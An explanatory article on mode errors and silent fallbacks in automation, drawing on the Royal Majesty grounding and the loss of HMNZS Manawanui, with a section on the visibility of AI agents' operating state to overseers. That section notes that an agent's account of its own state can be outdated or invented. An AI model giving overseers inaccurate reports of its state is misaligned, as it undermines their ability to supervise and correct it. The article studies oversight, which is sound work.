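# Silent mode degradation in automated systems and the visibility of AI agents' operating state

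## What operating modes and fallbacks are, and how people lose track of them

Many automated machines respond to the same input differently depending on how they are set. Each such setting is a mode, and people who use or supervise these machines are sometimes wrong about which mode is active. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an example with a car's cruise control. Degani was driving in slow traffic on a rainy night and set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control without cancelling it, and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the setting, and the car had no light to remind him. He lifted his foot to coast down the ramp, but when the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again.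 He lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection.

Lifting the foot would have been right with the cruise control off, so it was a mode error, meaning an action or failure to act that would have been right in the mode the person believed was active but is wrong in the actual one. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats such errors as joint breakdowns of person and machine, since they require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input in different modes. The car's design contributed a lot to this error. Andre and Degani point out that the switches look the same whether the cruise control is on with no speed set or engaged and temporarily overridden. When the driver lifts off, the car keeps slowing in the first case but slows to 40 and stays there in the second. Even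 a driver who understood the system perfectly would have to remember what had happened ten miles earlier to know which to expect.

Some machines also switch to a fallback, a substitute method, data source or model that takes over when the preferred one fails or is blocked. A ship that loses its satellite position can continue by dead reckoning (DR), which means estimating its position from a past position, heading and speed. The estimate drifts as wind and current push the ship, but officers who know they are relying on DR can check it against landmarks or radar. Otherwise, they face a silent degradation, which is a loss of accuracy, capability or authority that the supervisor does not notice because the system does not show it or shows it where nobody looks. This happened in 1995 on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which sailed on after its officers failed to notice that it had lost satellite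 positioning.

A mode indicator is any light, label, sound or message that indicates which mode is active. The mode is only one part of the system's operating state, which also includes who has control, the permissions, the data sources, the active fallbacks and the confidence. A supervisor needs to know all of these, and can be wrong about them in four ways.

- The machine changes by itself. In 2004 a New Zealand ferry's steering system probably dropped from following a programmed route to plain autopilot, and neither the master nor the mate noticed, according to MarineGyaan's *Loss of mode awareness leading to a near-grounding*.
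- A person changes a setting and forgets it, as Degani did with the cruise control.
- A command means something different from what the person expected. In one airliner that Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe, pilots enter a rate of descent of 2,500 feet per minute and a descent angle of 2.5 degrees on the same display, where the two look almost alike.
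- Control sits at another console. An officer turns the wheel at one console while a different one has the steering, and the rudder does not respond.

The four can combine. Degani forgot a setting, and then the machine changed by itself when the speed fell to 40.

### Why supervising automation is hard

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic account of why people miss such mismatches. She wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. She began with designers who see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. These designers automate what they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which may be an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody has planned support for. In practice, operators monitor the automation and, when it isn't working properly, take over or call someone more experienced.

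Taking over requires skills that the automation has stopped the operator from practising. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become inexperienced again. An operator who must act at once in an emergency also has only minimal information about the plant's current state, whereas people who controlled a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what it was doing. An emergency usually means that something unusual is wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than normal despite being out of practice.

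Bainbridge thought that parts of the monitoring task were impossible. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when they fail. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Also, where a plant uses a computer because it decides faster, and on more variables, than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and that judgement is hard to rely on if the plant uses the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

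An automatic controller compensates for disturbances, so it can hide a developing fault until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore rejected graceful degradation, a gradual loss of performance, as an aim for computers and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously." This rule is more workable if it allows a fallback to take over as long as the change is obvious. She noted herself that an aircraft in the air cannot simply shut down, and a ship that switched off its navigation at every lost signal would be no safer. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, chose something close to this rule of obvious fallbacks. Under its *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (2007), dead reckoning should fill in missing data for automatic control as far as practicable. When navigational information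 fails, the display should carry a permanent indication of the failed input and the fallback in use.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and gave no measure of how often operators fail. Sarter and Woods, at Ohio State University, had some measurements from cockpits and a different explanation. They drafted their argument in 1993 and published it in *Human Factors* in 1995.

Research on mode errors started with devices such as word processors, which do nothing until the user acts, so having the wrong mode in mind caused no trouble until the user pressed a key. Sarter and Woods observed that early automation had few modes, could show the active one in a single place, and made the effects of a mistake visible quickly. Newer systems lost these protections as designers added options. The flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed path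 from takeoff through landing, gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude and spread its mode indications across several displays. It could change mode without pilot input at that moment, either on reaching a programmed altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration. A wrong setting might also have no visible effect for a long time. A pilot can therefore commit a mode error by failing to intervene.

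Sarter and Woods defined mode awareness as the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. IMO's definition covers only the mariner's perception of the active modes. The difference matters because pilots look at the indicators when they expect a change, rather than watching them continuously. A pilot who expects no change may miss one that the display shows correctly.

Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a mission on a part-task simulator, with events chosen to test what the pilots understood. During an aborted takeoff, 65% of them did not realize that the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, was controlling thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Of these pilots, 15% could describe the active settings afterwards, so they had the knowledge but had not applied it in time. Four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, but one of them said he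 was trying to follow procedure and had not understood what the automation was doing. Only five knew when to expect the indication that the mode for breaking off a landing would be available.

A study of twenty pilots in a deliberately difficult scenario cannot show how common such lapses are on ordinary flights, but its result counts against trying to solve the problem by teaching people more facts about the system. Sarter and Woods traced the failures to faulty mental models and opaque indications, and held designers responsible for both. They suggested fewer modes, training pilots to use their knowledge under realistic conditions, and better displays, including signals by sound or touch because pilots' eyes are often busy. They also considered a rule requiring every member of the team, human and machine, to agree to each input, but doubted it because automation that needs constant agreement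 recreates the work it was supposed to save.

### Steering and positioning equipment on a ship

The watchkeeper is the officer responsible for a ship's navigation during a period of duty. A bridge console is a workstation with displays and controls, and a ship may have several from which someone can steer. An autopilot steers without anyone at the wheel. In heading mode, it keeps the bow pointing in a preset direction. BSI's *Ships and marine technology heading control systems*, an international standard, covers this basic function. Wind and current can still push the ship sideways while it holds its heading. Raymarine's *Track mode*, a page from a manufacturer's manual, describes a mode that steers along a planned route and corrects for this drift. Course mode varies more between autopilots. The shipping news outlet DCN reports that on the ferry Aratere, the autopilot in course mode did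 not begin a programmed turn until someone pressed an "execute" button.

A satellite receiver calculates the ship's position from satellite radio signals. A thruster is a propulsion unit that can push a ship sideways, or in any direction if it rotates. Crews use it mostly to manoeuvre at low speed and hold position. A voyage data recorder stores bridge audio and data such as position, speed and heading so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.

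Takeover is when a person or console takes control from automation or from another console. IMO's 2007 standards allow only one console, clearly indicated, to control an automatic function at any time. After a manual override, automatic functions should resume only with a message and an intentional action by the operator, whereas Degani's cruise control resumed without either. The standards also call for checking data against at least two independent sensors or sources, where the ship has them. A common-source check lacks this independence because it compares two values derived from the same inputs, which agree even when both are wrong. For example, two chart displays fed by one faulty receiver will match. The standards cover equipment installed since 2011, and a given ship's equipment may be older or may not comply.

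### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model running in a loop with tools, so it takes actions as well as producing text. The model is the trained network that generates text, including requests to use a tool. Tools are functions such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it instructions, runs its tools and enforces permissions. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. On a long task, the harness may shorten or drop earlier material to make room.

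Permission settings determine which actions the harness carries out immediately, which it holds for approval and which it refuses. They largely set the agent's autonomy level, meaning how much it may do before a person must approve or can intervene. Model routing automatically chooses which model handles a request, so a user can select one model and receive an answer from another. The overseer is the person who is responsible for supervising the agent and can stop or correct it.

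These parts make all four mismatches possible. A router can switch models in the middle of a task. An overseer can grant a broad permission for one job and forget it before the next. An agent told to tidy a folder may list suggestions in a read-only session but delete files in another. The agent's permissions may depend on an administrator's setting on a screen that the overseer never opens.

The difficulties that Bainbridge described also apply to AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends her argument to agents and lists cognitive overload from their long and complex outputs among the problems to prevent. An overseer of agents may have far too much to look at, unlike Bainbridge's operator, who had too little. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adds that a user can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while attending only superficially to the details that need judgement.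 A record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that anyone was supervising.

### Where the comparison with ships is weak

A watchkeeper who knows an autopilot's mode can predict most of what it will do next. In heading mode, for example, it follows fixed rules, within the limits of its sensors and the sea. An agent with the same model, permissions and instructions may take different steps on two runs, because models usually pick their output partly at random and because a small change in wording, or in a file the agent reads, can change everything it does afterwards. Even a perfect mode indicator would show an overseer only what the agent is able and allowed to do, and much of its actual behaviour would remain hard to predict. Sarter and Woods treated anticipating a system's behaviour as half of mode awareness, and the pilots they studied struggled with it even when the machine followed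 fixed rules. Anticipating what an agent will do is harder. Permissions are a partial exception, because they hold whatever the model produces if the harness enforces them properly.

Unlike an autopilot, an agent can also describe its own state in words, which could help an overseer who asks. But the answer comes from the same model whose behaviour is in question, and the model may lack the relevant facts. Software outside the model records the router's choice and the permissions in force, and the model can't reliably report them unless they are put into its context window. A correct description, an outdated one and an invented one can all seem equally plausible. Asking the model to confirm its own account comes close to a common-source check. The model's stated confidence raises the same difficulty. Its value to an overseer depends on calibration, which is how closely it matches actual success.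 Predictions given 80% confidence should come true about 80% of the time.

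## Royal Majesty, 1995: satellite positioning lost without the officers noticing

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island and 17 miles west of where its officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people aboard were injured, and five tugs pulled the ship off the sand within a day, but the grounding caused about $2 million in damage and $5 million in lost revenue. The weather was clear, the sea was calm, and the engines and steering worked.

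The main account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Because the ship grounded in international waters, the NTSB could only take part in a Coast Guard inquiry and had no power of its own to question witnesses or demand records.

The ship's satellite receiver lost its signal for good at about 13:11, 69 minutes after departure. This timing comes from the bell log, an automatic record kept at the back of the bridge, which took its course and speed from the receiver. The log shows a first interruption at 12:52 and a return to the correct course and speed at 13:09. From about 13:11 until after the ship reached Boston, it alternated between courses of 197° and 0° and gave the speed as 12.7 knots, while the ship was actually steering about 336°. Evidence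 that an input had failed was therefore available on the bridge for the rest of the voyage.

The NTSB wrote that the crew failed to detect the problem for more than 34 hours, which is roughly the time from departure to grounding. The ship grounded about 33.5 hours after the first interruption and about 33.2 hours after the complete one. The 33.2-hour figure is the right one for calculating how fast the ship drifted.

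### Four signals that did not reach the officers

In February 1995, the ship's owner, Majesty Cruise Line, had moved the antenna from the radar mast to the roof of the bridge to give it a clearer view of the satellites. Its cable lay unsecured on the roof, where someone could kick it or trip over it. After the grounding, investigators found that the cable had separated from its connector at the antenna, but they could not establish why. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002), which reconstructs the voyage from the crew's point of view, suggests that someone lowering flags after departure may have stumbled over the cable, though there is no direct evidence for this.

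In tests at Raytheon, the receiver's manufacturer, one to three connected strands of the cable's shield wire were enough to keep the receiver working. A complete break triggered its fallback within two or three seconds. A cable connected by only a few strands would explain why the signal came back for nearly three minutes before it failed permanently.

The fallback was dead reckoning. Raytheon had designed the receiver in the mid to late 1980s, before the satellite system was fully operational, when ships still commonly navigated this way. The receiver took the heading from the ship's gyrocompass and the speed from its speed log, and moved the last satellite position forward accordingly. When it switched over, it gave four signals:

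- It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm.
- It showed SOL and DR on its screen for as long as the fallback lasted. SOL, short for "solution", meant that it could not calculate a position from satellites.
- It changed a status field in the data it sent to other equipment from valid to invalid.
- It closed an electronic switch to which an installer could connect a light or a loud alarm.

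The officers had little chance of hearing the chirp. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter the agency sent two months after the accident, the receiver was on a chart table behind a wall, about 15 feet behind the console from which the officers ran the ship. That distance and the faintness of the chirp seem enough to explain this. Lützhöft and Dekker add that the work of departure, particularly dropping off the harbour pilot, could have drowned out the sound, but the timing does not fit this very well, since the pilot left at about 12:30, some 40 minutes before the signal failed for good.

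The officers' failure to notice the letters on the screen is harder to explain, because they read that screen every hour to plot the ship's position. SOL and DR were about one-sixth the size of the latitude and longitude digits, which looked the same as when they came from satellites. The watch officers testified that they knew what the letters meant but did not see them on this voyage. They had seen the letters many times before, during short losses of signal, and the NTSB thought they had perhaps learned to pay them little attention.

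Nobody had connected anything to the alarm switch. The agency concluded that an external alarm, or a chirp that continued until someone silenced it, would have alerted the officers shortly after they left port.

That left the status field in the messages exchanged by equipment on the bridge, which used a format called NMEA 0183, after the National Marine Electronics Association. Degani, the driver in the cruise control case and a former ship's officer, gives a simplified version of these messages in a book chapter, *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*. Each message contained the name of the sending device, the time, the latitude, the longitude and the word "valid". After the cable parted, the messages kept the same form and the positions kept changing as the ship moved, but the last word changed to "invalid".

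The device name still labeled the messages as coming from a GPS satellite receiver. The standard had a message for indicating which navigation system a combined receiver was using, but dead reckoning was not an option. Raytheon therefore kept the GPS name and relied on the status field.

The designers at STN Atlas, which made the autopilot and its console, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send empty position fields, stop transmitting, or repeat the same position. Empty fields or a loss of transmission would have made the autopilot switch to its own dead reckoning and highlight this on all its displays, and a repeated position would have set off an alarm. But the designers had not programmed the autopilot to read the status field, so it accepted a moving, plausible position that the receiver had marked as invalid.

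Either company could probably have prevented this. The NTSB noted that the standard already had a message type for dead-reckoned positions, which Raytheon did not use. It also noted that STN Atlas claimed compatibility with a version of the standard that included the status field. STN Atlas replied that during the ship's construction it had heard that Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, would back up the satellite receiver. Nobody had told it that the receiver would fall back to dead reckoning.

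So the console looked the same as before. In its navigation mode, the autopilot steered to keep the reported position on the planned track. The reported position left out the effects of wind and current, so the autopilot did not correct for them. The ship drifted steadily sideways while the map on the radar screen showed it on course.

### Why the position alarm stayed quiet

The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It continuously calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed too much from the receiver's position. The crew could set the limit anywhere from 10 to 990 metres, and on this voyage it was 200. While satellite data was coming in, the two positions were independent, because one came from satellites and the other from the gyrocompass and speed log. Once the receiver fell back to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same gyrocompass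 and speed log, so the alarm could not detect an error they shared.

Suppose the ship steers 336° for an hour at 14 knots while wind and current carry it half a mile to the west-southwest. The receiver and the autopilot each move the last position forward by 14 miles on a heading of 336°. The difference between them is practically zero, although both are now wrong by half a mile, or about 930 metres. After 33 hours both are wrong by 17 miles, more than 150 times the alarm limit, but they still agree so closely that even the minimum limit of 10 metres would not have set off the alarm. A second alarm, for leaving the planned track, also failed because it compared the track with the receiver's position, which the autopilot was keeping on the track.

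The Loran-C receiver could have provided an independent check. It was mounted close to the satellite receiver, used different transmitters, and needed neither the gyrocompass nor the speed log. It also sent its position to the autopilot, but the autopilot used only the source the crew had selected and could not compare the two.

The error in the satellite receiver's position grew to 17 miles in 33.2 hours, an average drift of 0.51 knots. At that rate, it would have reached one mile in just under two hours. An alarm set to sound when the satellite and Loran-C positions differed by one mile would have gone off at about 15:10 on the first afternoon, 31 hours before the grounding.

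This assumes a constant drift rate and an exact Loran-C position, neither of which is certain. The NTSB estimated that the wind recorded over most of the voyage could produce a current of 0.32 knots, and that wind on the ship's high sides would add to the drift. With that current alone, the error would have taken about three hours to reach a mile.

Loran-C was also less accurate near Bermuda, where the navigator expected the two receivers to differ by half a mile to a mile even when both worked. A one-mile limit could therefore have caused false alarms there. If the Loran-C error pointed towards the planned track, it would have hidden some of the drift. But even with a mile of drift hidden, an alarm set at three miles would have sounded at about 21:00 on the first evening if the ship was drifting at the average rate.

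The evidence from the second day fits the average well, with one exception.

| Time | Hours since complete loss | Error at 0.51 knots | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:10, 9 June | 2.0 | 1.0 mile | None |
| 17:00, 10 June | 27.8 | 14.2 miles | The chief officer testified to a difference of about 1 mile between the receivers |
| 19:20, 10 June | 30.1 | 15.4 miles | The ship passed 1.5 miles from a buoy that was probably one about 17 miles west of its planned track |
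| 20:42, 10 June | 31.5 | 16.1 miles | Fishing crews saw a cruise ship about 16 miles west of the Boston traffic lanes |
| 22:25, 10 June | 33.2 | 17.0 miles | The Loran-C receiver showed the true position at the grounding |

The chief officer, however, testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and again at 18:00, and that both times Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the satellite position. By then the ship was some 14 miles from the satellite position, in a more westerly direction. It could not have gone from one mile off at 18:00 to about 15 miles off at 19:20. The NTSB found no sign that the Loran-C receiver had malfunctioned, and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

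Lützhöft and Dekker point out that it is hard to judge a distance from two sets of coordinates without plotting them. This is a fair point for an error of a mile or two, but it is weaker for an error of 14 miles, since the two longitudes should have differed by about a quarter of a degree.

### The cues on the last evening

Even without Loran-C, the officers had several chances to notice the problem, but most of their routine checks relied on the satellite receiver. The master (captain) required them to plot the ship's position on the paper chart every hour, apparently as a check on the automation. The officers took the coordinates from the receiver, so the plotted positions agreed with the radar map, which used the same receiver. When the master came to the bridge, he compared the chart with the map and saw no problem. The company's written instructions told officers to check the position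 at least every 30 minutes, but did not say how.

The ship was due to enter the Boston traffic lanes, which keep northbound and southbound ships apart and clear of the shoals. A buoy called BA marks the entrance. At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target about 7 miles away, just where the map showed BA. It was probably the AR buoy, which marked a wreck 15 miles from BA. The error in the ship's position happened to be about equal to the distance between the two buoys. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself. He told the master that the ship had passed BA, without mentioning that he had not confirmed it by eye, and the master did not ask. He also did not mention this to the second officer, who relieved him at 20:00.

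The second officer reduced the range of the only radar in use from 12 miles to 6. Lützhöft and Dekker defend this as normal practice near shore, since it gives a more detailed picture of nearby dangers. But the shorter range also helped keep Nantucket off the screen. At about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket. The towers were about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and not normally visible from there. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing further.

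At about the same time, the crews of two fishing boats noticed a cruise ship where large ships did not normally go. They radioed it in English, giving a position but no ship's name or warning of danger, and discussed it with each other in Portuguese. The NTSB could not establish whether the second officer heard them. It considered his lack of response reasonable, since the position they gave was about 17 miles from where he believed he was.

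The second officer never saw the next buoy, BB, either by eye or on radar. The master asked about it twice, by telephone at about 21:45 and in person at about 22:00, and both times the second officer said he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. A few minutes after the master left, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, a sign of shallows, and again the second officer did nothing. At about 22:20 the ship swerved. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to starboard, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

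The depth sounder could have warned the officers without relying on their judgement or the ship's calculated position. The crew normally set its alarm to go off at sea when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. In port they set it to 0 metres so that it would not sound constantly. Nobody had changed it back, which was the same kind of lapse as Degani's with the cruise control. Nobody had put the depth reading on the console either, though this took one press of a button. The NTSB estimated that either step could have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

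### Primary/backup inversion

The officers had some reason to trust the position alarm when it was silent. Before the owner moved the antenna, parts of the ship sometimes blocked the satellite signals. The reported position then jumped, and so did the map on the radar screen, which the crew called "chopping". The jumps took the receiver's position more than 200 metres from the autopilot's, so the alarm usually sounded. In the crew's experience, bad satellite data came with a loud alarm and an unsteady map. The cable failure produced neither, because the receiver continued smoothly from its last good position by dead reckoning.

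The NTSB called this a possible case of primary/backup inversion, a term from a 1980 paper on cockpit automation by Wiener and Curry. In such cases, people come to rely on a backup warning and stop checking the primary indicator. Here the primary indicators were the letters SOL and DR, and the backup was the position alarm. The agency had seen the same pattern in the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet in Michigan. The crew tried to take off with the aircraft in the wrong configuration, apparently because they relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps and slats.

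Relying on a backup is dangerous because it may detect only some of the failures that the primary indicator would show. The position alarm detected jumps, and nobody on the bridge seems to have known that it could not detect a smooth change to dead reckoning. Lützhöft and Dekker add that moving the antenna made this worse. The move mostly stopped the chopping, so the failures that the alarm could detect became rare and the crew trusted the system more, while the failure it could not detect was still possible.

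### The dispute over blame

The NTSB named four probable causes:

- the watch officers' overreliance on the automated features of the bridge system
- the company's failure to make sure that its officers had adequate training in those features and in their implications for how a bridge team works
- deficiencies in the design and implementation of the bridge system and in the procedures for operating it
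- the second officer's failure to take corrective action after several cues that the ship was off course.

It added two contributing factors: inadequate international standards for training officers on ships with such equipment, and inadequate international standards for designing, installing and testing the equipment.

Lützhöft and Dekker object to how the agency treated the officers. In their view, it cited research showing that people monitor automation badly and then blamed the officers for doing so. They work from the principle of local rationality, which holds that people do what makes sense given their knowledge, goals and limited attention at the time. They therefore ask why the officers found their actions reasonable, rather than which better actions they failed to take.

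Their main argument depends on the difference between available data and observable data. The letters DR were available on the screen for 33 hours. To observe the problem, an officer had to walk to the chart table, look for something other than the position he had come to read, and work out what the letters meant for the ship's course. A display is observable in their sense if it helps people see something they did not expect, which this display failed to do. They write that the officers overlooked the warnings because "there were no warnings", meaning that nothing struck the officers as a warning.

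This explains the first 30 hours well. The position looked normal, the map was steady, the alarm was silent, and the system had been reliable for three years. None of the officers had served on a ship with an integrated bridge before. They had learned the system mostly on the job. Its manufacturer offered classroom and simulator courses, but the company did not buy them and no regulation required them.

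It explains the last two hours less well. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the second officer may have seen reporting the BB buoy as the same thing as reporting that the ship had reached the buoy's position. But the master had asked whether he had seen it, and his false answer took away the master's best chance to investigate. They also suggest that he may have discounted the lookouts because of their training or rank, but they give no evidence from the inquiry for this. They somewhat overstate their case against the agency, since two of its four probable causes and both contributing factors concern the company, the equipment and the standards.

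In *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, Degani takes a position between the two. He faults the crew for relying too much on the automation, not using the depth sounder and ignoring clues, but asks how they could have understood the system without training. He sees the real problem as the interaction between the people and the machines. He argues that a display for people should not hide critical information or misrepresent the machine's mode, and applies the same rule to the link between the receiver and the autopilot. He calls that link incorrect because it passed on dead-reckoned positions as if they came from satellites. Researchers have also formally tested the officers' side of the problem by modelling the equipment as a state machine.

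In *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident*, Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues (2003) graphed the accident's causes, counting one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. In their draft, the failure to correct the error has three branches: the officers' checks, the depth alarm, and the error detection built into the bridge system. The third branch includes the inputs shared by the receiver and the autopilot as a cause. If the graph is right, success in any one branch would have prevented the grounding.

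Such a graph doesn't show how to divide the blame, because every necessary cause is equally necessary. But some remedies would have worked earlier than others. A connected alarm would have alerted the crew at 12:52 on the first day, while a more careful second officer could have prevented the grounding in the last two hours, after the ship had sailed for more than 30 hours with a false position.

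### The recommendations and the data standard

The NTSB issued five urgent recommendations in August 1995 and 28 more in its final report. Those to the company covered formal training, regular reviews of its officers' performance, the routing of cables, and watchkeeping practices that use more than one source of position. Those on equipment correspond closely to the failures on the voyage:

- Raytheon should build receivers whose alarms continue until someone silences them, and which identify themselves as combined instruments and state their mode.
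- STN Atlas should design bridge systems that compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew to changes in a receiver's accuracy, selection or mode.
- The National Marine Electronics Association should give its data standard an explicit way to indicate dead reckoning.
- The Coast Guard should ask the International Maritime Organization to require independent receivers, clear alerts about invalid or conflicting data, and failure modes and effects analysis. In this method, engineers list the ways in which each part can fail and trace what each failure would do to the whole system.

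The last item matters because each device on the Royal Majesty did roughly what its own designers intended, and the fault appeared only when an installer connected them. The agency therefore wanted the analysis repeated once all the connected equipment was final, unless the first analysis had already covered it. It also wanted an independent authority to inspect such bridges at installation and periodically afterwards.

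An alarm that somebody had to silence, as the agency recommended, would have sounded at every loss of signal during chopping, and the agency itself warned that frequent alerts make people less sensitive to them. Such an alarm works best where false or trivial alerts are rare, as they were on this ship after the antenna moved.

Lützhöft and Dekker argue that an alarm amounting to "I am now in DR mode" is not enough, because the officer still has to work out the consequences. They say displays should draw attention to changes, help people anticipate what will happen next, and let them spot abnormalities at a glance instead of by calculation. On the Royal Majesty's map, for example, a circle of possible positions that widened every hour would have conveyed more than the letters DR did. Their paper does not test any such display.

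After the accident, the company installed a different satellite receiver. According to the NTSB, this one could not do dead reckoning, and it sent empty position fields when it lost the satellites. The autopilot's designers had expected receivers to behave this way, so a loss of signal should now cause an immediate alarm. The ship still had a fallback, because the autopilot could do its own dead reckoning and showed on its displays when it was doing so.

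Version 2.3 of the data standard, NMEA 0183, later added the explicit indication that the agency had asked for. Several types of message gained a mode indicator, with the letter E for an estimated, or dead-reckoned, position. According to *NMEA-0183 message*, a help page from the manufacturer Trimble, the older status field must be "not valid" in every mode except autonomous and differential, which are both kinds of satellite positioning. The grounding may not have been the reason for the change. The documentation of gpsd, a program that reads data from satellite receivers, attributes the new field to the needs of the US Federal Aviation Administration.

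Under the newer standard, a receiver in the same condition as the Royal Majesty's would send both "not valid" and "estimated". This helps only if the equipment at the other end reads the fields, and in 1995 the autopilot ignored a status field that was already correct. A manual from JRC, a marine electronics maker, describes a device that checks the status first and then the mode indicator. If either one rules out the position, the device goes on to the next message of another type.

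## HMNZS Manawanui and Big Orange XVIII: hand steering with the autopilot still on

The Royal Majesty's receiver switched to its fallback automatically, but officers on HMNZS Manawanui and the Big Orange XVIII turned on the autopilot themselves. They later failed to realize it was still on and tried to steer with hand controls that no longer set the ship's direction. Both crews concluded that the machinery had broken down. As a result, the New Zealand navy lost the Manawanui, a survey ship, in 2024, and the Big Orange XVIII, an oil well service vessel, hit a platform in the Norwegian North Sea in 2009.

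Both ships had azimuth thrusters, which rotate and also serve as a rudder. An officer turns the ship by rotating them and stops it by pointing them backwards and adding power. The hand controls set both direction and power. With the autopilot on, the thrusters did not respond to the direction control, but adding power still made the ship go faster.

### The loss of the Manawanui

On 5 October 2024 the Manawanui was surveying uncharted water south of Upolu, Samoa, ahead of a Commonwealth summit, with 75 people aboard. The wind was 20 to 25 knots, visibility was more than 10 miles, and the sun had not set. The main account is the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, the report of a military panel that heard 64 witnesses and used the ship's voyage data recorder.

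The ship was running back and forth along survey lanes, recording sonar data on the straight stretches and pausing the recording for turns, so the steering mode changed often. According to the Court, the watchkeeper was steering by hand at 18:04:10, on autopilot by 18:06:20, by hand again at 18:11:13 and back on autopilot at about 18:13:08, three changes in nine minutes. The turn at 18:11:13 put the ship on a heading of 340°, towards land, as the first part of a longer turn to the east. Nobody on the recording said the new course aloud, and the timeline has no spoken mention of the autopilot being switched on. Twenty-eight seconds after it was switched on, the watchkeeper and the officer supervising him were discussing machinery breakdown drills and how to get the anchors ready.

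| Time | Since autopilot went on | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | 0:00 | Autopilot on, heading 340° |
| 18:14:47 | 1:39 | Watchkeeper orders a turn to starboard; the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:20 | 2:12 | An alarm starts on the electronic chart |
| 18:15:57 | 2:49 | Watchkeeper reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | 3:35 | Watchkeeper orders both thrusters astern at 80% power |
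| 18:17:00 | 3:52 | 100% power; both thrusters still drive the ship ahead |
| 18:17:20 | 4:12 | Commanding officer reaches the bridge |
| 18:17:59 | 4:51 | Grinding noise; first grounding, at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:18:23 | 5:15 | Watchkeeper reports that he has shut the engines down |
| 18:27:40 | 14:32 | Autopilot off |
| 18:28:00 | 14:52 | Both thrusters respond |

The ship hit the reef 3 minutes and 12 seconds after the first order that had no effect. The watchkeeper took 70 seconds of that time to say that anything was wrong, which left about two minutes. If the ship accelerated evenly from 6 knots, it was some 500 metres from the reef at that point, probably enough room to turn or stop with working controls. The autopilot stayed on for 9 minutes and 41 seconds after the grounding.

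During the first 90 seconds of those minutes, the ship kept scraping over the reef until it stuck, a distance the Court puts at 365 metres. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) had given 635 metres, but the two positions in the final report are only about 310 metres apart in a straight line, so the lower figure looks right. At 18:46 the commanding officer gave the order to prepare to abandon ship. Everyone survived, but the ship caught fire, capsized and sank the next day.

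### Mistaking a mode for a breakdown

The officers decided that they had lost control of the thrusters. This was a reasonable first guess, because a thruster that does not respond to its control looks the same from the bridge whether it has failed or is being controlled by the autopilot. A week earlier, a thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand by a day, and the two officers had just been talking about breakdowns. Both may have helped bring that explanation to mind.

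The crew's next actions would have suited a weak or failing thruster, but most of them made things worse. The watchkeeper tried to turn more sharply while raising power from 40% to about 50%, and then to about 75% with the controls at 90°. The ship held its heading and sped up. The supervisor called for the bow thruster, but bow thrusters do little at speed (on the Big Orange they could not change the heading above 5 knots), and the Manawanui was already making about 6 knots. The supervisor then suggested turning to port instead, with help from the wind and sea, but a turn to port with the main thrusters depended on the same controls as a turn to starboard.

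Then the watchkeeper ordered full astern. The thrusters received the extra power but did not rotate, so they drove the ship ahead at full power. The ship covered the half mile to the reef in about three minutes, instead of the five it would have taken at a steady 6 knots.

Shutting down the engines would at least have removed the thrust. The watchkeeper called for an emergency shutdown at 18:17:03 but didn't report having done it until 80 seconds later, when the ship had been aground for 24 seconds. The supervisor ordered the anchors dropped at 18:17:24, and the crew did so at about 18:22. The shutdown may also have made the real problem harder to find. Thrusters without power do not respond in any mode, so when the crew selected the backup controls at 18:19:58, the lack of response was even more consistent with a breakdown.

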